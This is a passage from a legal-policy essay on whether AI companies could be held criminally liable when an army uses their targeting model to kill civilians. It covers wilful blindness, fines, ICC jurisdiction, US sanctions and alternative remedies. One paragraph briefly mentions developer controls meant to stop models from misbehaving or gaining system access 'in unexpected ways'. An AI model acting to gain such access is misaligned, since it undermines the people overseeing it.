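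All this weakens the claim that nobody at an AI company knows all the relevant facts, but mainly when the fault is in the model itself. In the example, a release review would probably have brought the evaluator's report to the executive's attention. It would not have covered the farms or the missing human check, because the sales and support engineers learned of these after the sale, and renewing the contract would not have prompted another release review.

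OpenAI investigates how customers use its models after release, but the problems that 日本時事新聞 lists are cyberattacks, biological weapons, the copying of models and misbehaviour by the models themselves. The accord's controls are meant to stop models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". Neither the investigations nor the controls are designed to reveal that an army is bombing farmers. On a classified network, OpenAI might not see the model's use at all. Many targeting systems also come from defence contractors that have not signed the accord.

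### Do records convict executives or teach them not to look?

Lawyers who want to hold developers responsible tend to ask for more records. Stamp argues in *Assessments of Liability for Violations of International Law* that, to judge autonomous weapons, courts will need to know what people in the company did and decided at each stage, and why, as well as the technical specifications.

Records would give prosecutors a suspect in this example. If a renewal form had listed the fault, the farms and the missing check, and the executive had signed it anyway, a Swedish court could consider whether she had been indifferent to the farmers' deaths. A French court could convict her if it found that she knew of the commanders' crime, and could then convict the company through her. The ICC would still require proof that she knew what the commanders intended.

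A signed form is also better evidence than a message that may never have arrived, like the email in Karma Al Khayat's case at the Lebanon tribunal. A log showing that the executive opened the evaluator's report and spent twenty minutes on it would leave much less doubt.

The most incriminating record would be of a decision to overrule the company's own safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would probably make the company safer, but it would also move the final decision from a few named leaders to a group whose members could each say they had gone along with the others. Prosecutors would have less of this problem if the group recorded how each member voted.

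But if executives risk prison only for what they know, some will prefer to know less. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the test results out of the summary, or to have outside counsel commission the most sensitive tests so that the company can claim legal privilege over them. The easiest way to avoid a damaging report is not to test for the fault at all. This incentive exists even though AI companies have other strong reasons to test their products, but there is no public evidence that they have done any of this to avoid liability for war crimes.

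Criminal law partly answers this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. The US Supreme Court drew on criminal law to set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

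An executive who receives an email headed "civilians misidentified as gunmen" and tells her assistant to keep such reports from her meets both conditions with respect to the fault in the model, but one who overlooks the email because she gets too many meets neither. The executive in the example suspected nothing, so the doctrine would not apply to her. Even the executive who sent the reports away avoided learning only about the fault, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that she knew, or had deliberately avoided learning, what the commanders were doing.

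It is unclear whether the ICC would accept wilful blindness as knowledge. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness and does not mention deliberate ignorance. The "consciously disregarded" test for civilian superiors in Article 28 suggests that the drafters knew how to write such a rule and left it out of Article 30. Judges could still treat the avoidance as evidence of actual knowledge, since someone who refuses to open a report because of its title has already learned a good deal about what it contains.

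A company can also organize itself so that no single person has reason to be suspicious. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the jury could find that the bank had wilfully broken the law if it had been "flagrantly indifferent" to its reporting duties. That rule applies to the organization, so it does not require finding one employee who deliberately avoided learning the facts. But the law specified exactly what the bank had to report, and a seller of targeting software may have no comparable duty to find out what its customers do.

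How much a company gains from keeping its executives ignorant depends on the rule for corporate guilt. Under the French rule, their ignorance protects both them and the company. Under Article 46C it protects only the executives, because the evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's even if her report never reaches them. Article 46C also covers constructive knowledge, meaning what the company should have known. A company that never tested its model could therefore be treated as knowing what the tests would have shown, if judges thought a careful seller of targeting software would have run them. Without that provision, a company would be better off not testing its model than testing it and filing the results.

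## What corporate criminal liability would change for AI companies

If every country adopted a rule like Article 46C and a court convicted the company whose targeting model helped an army kill forty farmers, its penalty would depend on the country. In several countries, the fine would be tiny.

### Fines and confiscation

In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That is about $55 million a day. OpenAI has probably grown since, so it would now earn the fixed sums below faster.

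| Law or case | Penalty on a company | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| France, complicity in crimes against humanity | Fine of up to €1 million | Half an hour |
| Germany, a manager's intentional offence | Fine of up to €10 million, or more if the company gained more | Five hours |
| Sweden, corporate fine on a large company | Up to 500 million kronor | One day |
| United States, Lafarge's guilty plea | $778 million in fines and forfeiture | Two weeks |
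| EU directive of 2024, serious breaches of sanctions | National maximum of at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover, or €40 million | 18 days, or less than a day where a country chose the fixed sum |

The French figure is low because the Criminal Code normally sets a company's maximum fine at five times the maximum for a person, and people convicted of crimes against humanity face life imprisonment but no fine. Since there is nothing to multiply, the code sets a flat €1 million instead. Lafarge's fine for financing terrorism was slightly higher. In some EU countries, a company could face a far larger fine for breaking sanctions than for helping with a massacre.

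Confiscation could cost much more. French courts can take all or part of the property of a company convicted of crimes against humanity. Swedish prosecutors want Orrön's profit from the Sudanese business. An AI developer that spends more on computing than it earns may have no profit to take, and a court would then need the power to confiscate everything the customer had paid.

The court might also order the company to destroy the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. A similar order could cover the model trained to pick out gunmen, though it would achieve little if the army had its own copy.

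### Contracts, compensation and reputation

Under EU procurement law, public authorities must exclude bidders convicted of fraud, corruption, terrorist financing and several other offences. The core crimes are not on the list, though authorities may still choose to exclude a company for grave professional misconduct.

Exclusion from government contracts could ruin a contractor that sells only to armies, but it would matter less to a company with millions of other customers. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract, for example, is worth up to $200 million, or 1 percent of its annualized revenue of $20 billion. A government is also unlikely to exclude a supplier whose model its own army used. Governments can cut off a company without a conviction, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic after the company refused certain military uses.

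A conviction could also lead to compensation. Crootof (2016) notes in *War Torts* that the Rome Statute was the first treaty to let individual victims seek remedies before an international court, but that the ICC's first reparations rulings provided only collective remedies. In Katanga's case, the judges later awarded each victim a symbolic $250. National courts can award far more. The Chiquita jury awarded about $4.8 million per death, and at that rate the farmers' families would receive about $190 million. Another jury might award a different amount, but compensation on this scale would cost the company far more than the French, German or Swedish fine.

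The effect on the company's reputation is harder to predict. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit after a newspaper report, without any prosecution. A conviction would carry more authority than a report and might influence banks, insurers and engineers choosing an employer. But no court has convicted an AI company of a core crime, so there is no evidence of how these groups would react.

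### Jurisdiction over American and Chinese companies

The United States and China have not joined the Rome Statute. Even if seven-eighths of the members ratified an amendment letting the International Criminal Court prosecute companies, the Court could try an American developer only if the alleged crime took place in a member state or a non-member accepted its jurisdiction for the case. The UN Security Council could refer other cases, but the United States and China can each veto a referral.

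Writing the software in California would not necessarily protect the company. The ICC charged Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan living in Paris, over crimes in Congo, although Rwanda is not a member. The judges dismissed the charges for other reasons.

The Court has much less power when a non-member state uses AI against its own population. *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes* (Swart, 2023) describes how China has used a smartphone app and face recognition to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2020 the ICC's prosecutor declined to open an investigation into alleged crimes there, mainly because they had taken place in China, which is not a member of the Court. For the same reason, the Court would have no jurisdiction over a Chinese company that supplied such a system.

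The United States objects that no international court should try citizens of a state that has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), Marc Weller replies that any state may already try foreigners for the core crimes under universal jurisdiction, so states should be able to pool this power and give it to a court. His argument is weaker for companies, because states can pool only powers they have, and some cannot prosecute companies at all.

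Since 2002 the United States has also signed agreements in which about a hundred governments promise not to surrender Americans to the ICC. Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute allows some agreements of this kind, though many lawyers think these go further than it permits. They would protect an American executive but would not directly protect a company, since a company cannot be physically surrendered. Under the Rome working paper of July 1998, however, an agreement that prevented the chief executive's surrender would have protected the company too, because the company's conviction depended on an individual's.

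National courts could still try AI companies. American prosecutors could charge an American company under the federal war crimes statute, but they are unlikely to do so if its customer was the US military. European prosecutors could charge a local subsidiary if they had jurisdiction over the crime, but the subsidiary may only have sold subscriptions.

### American sanctions on the Court

The US government is also trying to stop the ICC from functioning. On 9 October 2026 it put the whole Court on its sanctions list. It had already sanctioned 17 people under an executive order of February 2025, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the new measures bar the Court from using American banks, technology companies and dollars.

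Four licences soften the measures for now. The most important allows the transactions the Court needs to keep operating. It lasts 180 days and expires on 7 April 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes this period as time for member states to address American concerns. The other three licences cover information technology services, pensions and detainees.

On 7 December the Court's 125 members agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate. They did not adopt American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders, according to The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). In November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia had called for sitting heads of state to be exempt from the Court's jurisdiction. Three of the Court's judges are suing to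 overturn the sanctions on them and the order on which those sanctions are based (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

These sanctions would make a case against an American AI company very difficult. The campaign group DAWN (2026), which is also suing, warns that Americans who submit evidence to the Court or represent a victim there could face up to 20 years in prison. An engineer who wanted to give the prosecutor her company's logs might therefore need a licence from the US Treasury. If the Court convicted the company, the company would also need a licence to pay the fine lawfully.

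The European Union could use its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". The statute might lead a European bank to keep the Court's accounts open, but it could not make an American company hand over evidence.

### State-owned developers and downloadable models

A state-owned company is usually a separate legal person, so it could still be prosecuted under a rule that exempts only states, as Article 46C does. A laboratory inside a defence ministry is part of the state and would be exempt. Governments could therefore protect their developers by moving them from a company into a ministry.

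State-owned companies may also claim immunity. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal prosecution, but left open whether other rules might. Any fine on such a company ultimately comes out of public funds.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, raise a different problem because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce this on other people's computers.

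If an army used a downloaded model to commit a war crime, the model's maker would usually not know. Article 46C's constructive knowledge standard might still not make the maker liable, because expecting that someone will misuse a model is very different from knowing about a particular army's crimes. A contractor that adapted the model to pick out armed men would be a more suitable defendant. The maker could become liable later if it learned of the crimes and kept helping the army.

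A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut customers off and can see more of what they do, which gives prosecutors more evidence of what it knew. Stricter corporate liability might therefore encourage some developers to publish a model instead of hosting it, although commercial reasons will usually matter more.

### Alternatives to corporate criminal liability

Other proposals would make someone else answer for the forty deaths, or make it easier to prove a case against the company.

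| Approach | Whom it reaches | What must be proved | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate criminal liability | The company | A core crime, the company's help and its knowledge | The company, through fines, confiscation and sometimes compensation |
| State responsibility | The state whose army used the model | Conduct by the state that broke an international obligation | That state, usually to another state |
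| War torts | The state whose army used the weapon | A serious violation of the law of armed conflict, perhaps without fault | That state |
| Civil suits | The company and sometimes its managers | Usually fault and a link to the victim, on the balance of probabilities | The company or its insurer |
| Duties to assess customers | The company | A failure to check the customer or report what it found | The company, usually through a fine |
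| Liability for machines | The AI system | That the system caused the harm | Whoever provides the system's money |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | States, and companies through national law | That someone made, sold or used a prohibited system | Depends on national law |

### Making states pay

A state is responsible for what its army does, whatever the software company knew. If the army was foreign, the forty farmers' own state could bring a claim against that army's government. Weller notes that international courts now also accept claims over grave crimes from states that were not directly affected, provided the court has jurisdiction. South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza is an example. Awards can be large, as in 2022, when the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for damage during a war.

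But the money goes to a government, which may not pass it on to the families. If the army was attacking its own citizens, their government would be unlikely to sue itself. The company pays nothing unless its contract requires it to reimburse the state.

Crootof, an American law professor, wants to extend state responsibility through what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. She imagines an autonomous weapon that sinks a cruise ship after misidentifying it as an enemy vessel. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody is guilty of a war crime. She thinks a ban on such weapons is unlikely to succeed, and may be undesirable because they might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. She compares the problem to the machine accidents of the Industrial Revolution, which led courts to develop modern tort law.

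Crootof's proposal fits the version of the farmers' case in which the commanders honestly believed they were killing gunmen. But she defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, and the United States denies that an equipment failure is a violation in itself. She therefore also argues that states should be strictly liable.

States have little reason to agree. Crootof herself points out that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The states with the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most. If they accepted such a rule, they would have a financial reason to buy safer systems, which could influence developers without any company standing trial.

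### Civil suits and checks on customers

Civil suits put the cost directly on the company. In 2021, Rohingya refugees from Myanmar sued Facebook for £150 billion, far more than any fine in this field, accusing it of spreading the hatred behind the violence against them. But courts may award much less than plaintiffs claim, or nothing, and after *Cisco* foreign victims can rarely use American courts.

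American suppliers also have a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers it knew about. The company in the farmers' case might fail the last condition, because its evaluator knew about the fault with farm tools and nobody told the army. A court would still have to decide whether her knowledge counted as the company's, which is also a question in criminal law.

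Governments could instead require companies to investigate their customers before a sale. The EU's 2021 export regulation already imposes a limited duty on exporters of cyber-surveillance equipment that is outside the usual control list. An exporter must tell the authorities if its own checks show that the equipment is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and the authorities then decide whether the export needs a licence. Because this duty depends on the exporter's own checks, a company that checks very little will have little to report.

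A stronger rule would make it an offence not to check. Before renewing the contract for the targeting model, the executive would have to ask her staff about known faults, the area where the army was flying, and whether analysts still approved the targets. Before the strikes that summer, she would have learned of all three warning signs: the evaluator's report, the sales engineer's visit and the removal of the approval screen. If she did not ask, a regulator could fine the company without proving that a war crime had occurred or that anyone knew of one.

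This is the most promising way to prevent such deaths, because it applies before anyone is killed and punishes a company for staying ignorant. It would do less for the victims' families, since the fine goes to the state and does not establish who was responsible for the killings. It also works badly for downloadable models, whose makers may never learn who their users are.

### Liability for machines

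Swart argues that punishing programmers and companies is not enough and that courts should be able to hold AI systems themselves liable. Under her proposal, states would give these systems legal personality and amend Articles 1 and 25(1) of the Rome Statute. The ICC could then hold a system strictly liable for a crime it had caused, and people could still be liable as well. She suggests fines combined with guarantees that the conduct will not happen again.

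She reasonably points out that the law already treats companies as persons although they have no bodies. She also thinks her proposal would stop people from using machines to avoid responsibility, and that strict liability could serve aims other than retribution, such as deterring crimes and creating a historical record.

The main objection is that the core crimes require a guilty mind, and Swart accepts that AI systems lack one. The ICC judges in Bemba's case wrote that the Rome Statute "does not endorse the concept of strict liability". Many legal systems accept strict liability for traffic offences but not for murder. A finding of genocide that required no fault would condemn nobody, and Weigend identified the same difficulty with punishing companies without moral reproach.

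An AI system also has no money unless somebody gives it some, so a fine would fall on its maker, owner or insurer. A company could run thousands of copies of the same model, and it is unclear which would be the defendant. Swart supports strict liability with a passage from *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle. The passage, which comes from one judge's separate opinion, argues for making the manufacturer pay, so it supports liability for AI companies rather than for their products.

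### The autonomous weapons talks

States could also restrict the weapons themselves. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particularly harmful weapons, met in Geneva in November 2026. At the midpoint of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement.

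On 21 November, members of a UN arms conference agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on regulating autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The outcome could therefore be voluntary guidelines.

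A binding treaty could cover companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members, which include the United States, China and Russia, to prohibit individuals and legal persons, such as companies, from making or transferring chemical weapons, and to pass criminal laws against doing so. If a treaty on autonomous weapons contained a similar clause, a prosecutor could charge a company with supplying a prohibited system without having to prove that an army had used it to commit a war crime.

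In the farmers' case, much would depend on the treaty's wording. If the treaty banned systems that attack people without human approval, removing the approval screen might itself be an offence, even though the support engineer knew nothing about the farms. If the analysts had kept the screen and approved each target after a glance, the system might have remained legal. Such a treaty also would not cover AI that only helps police find people to arrest and torture.
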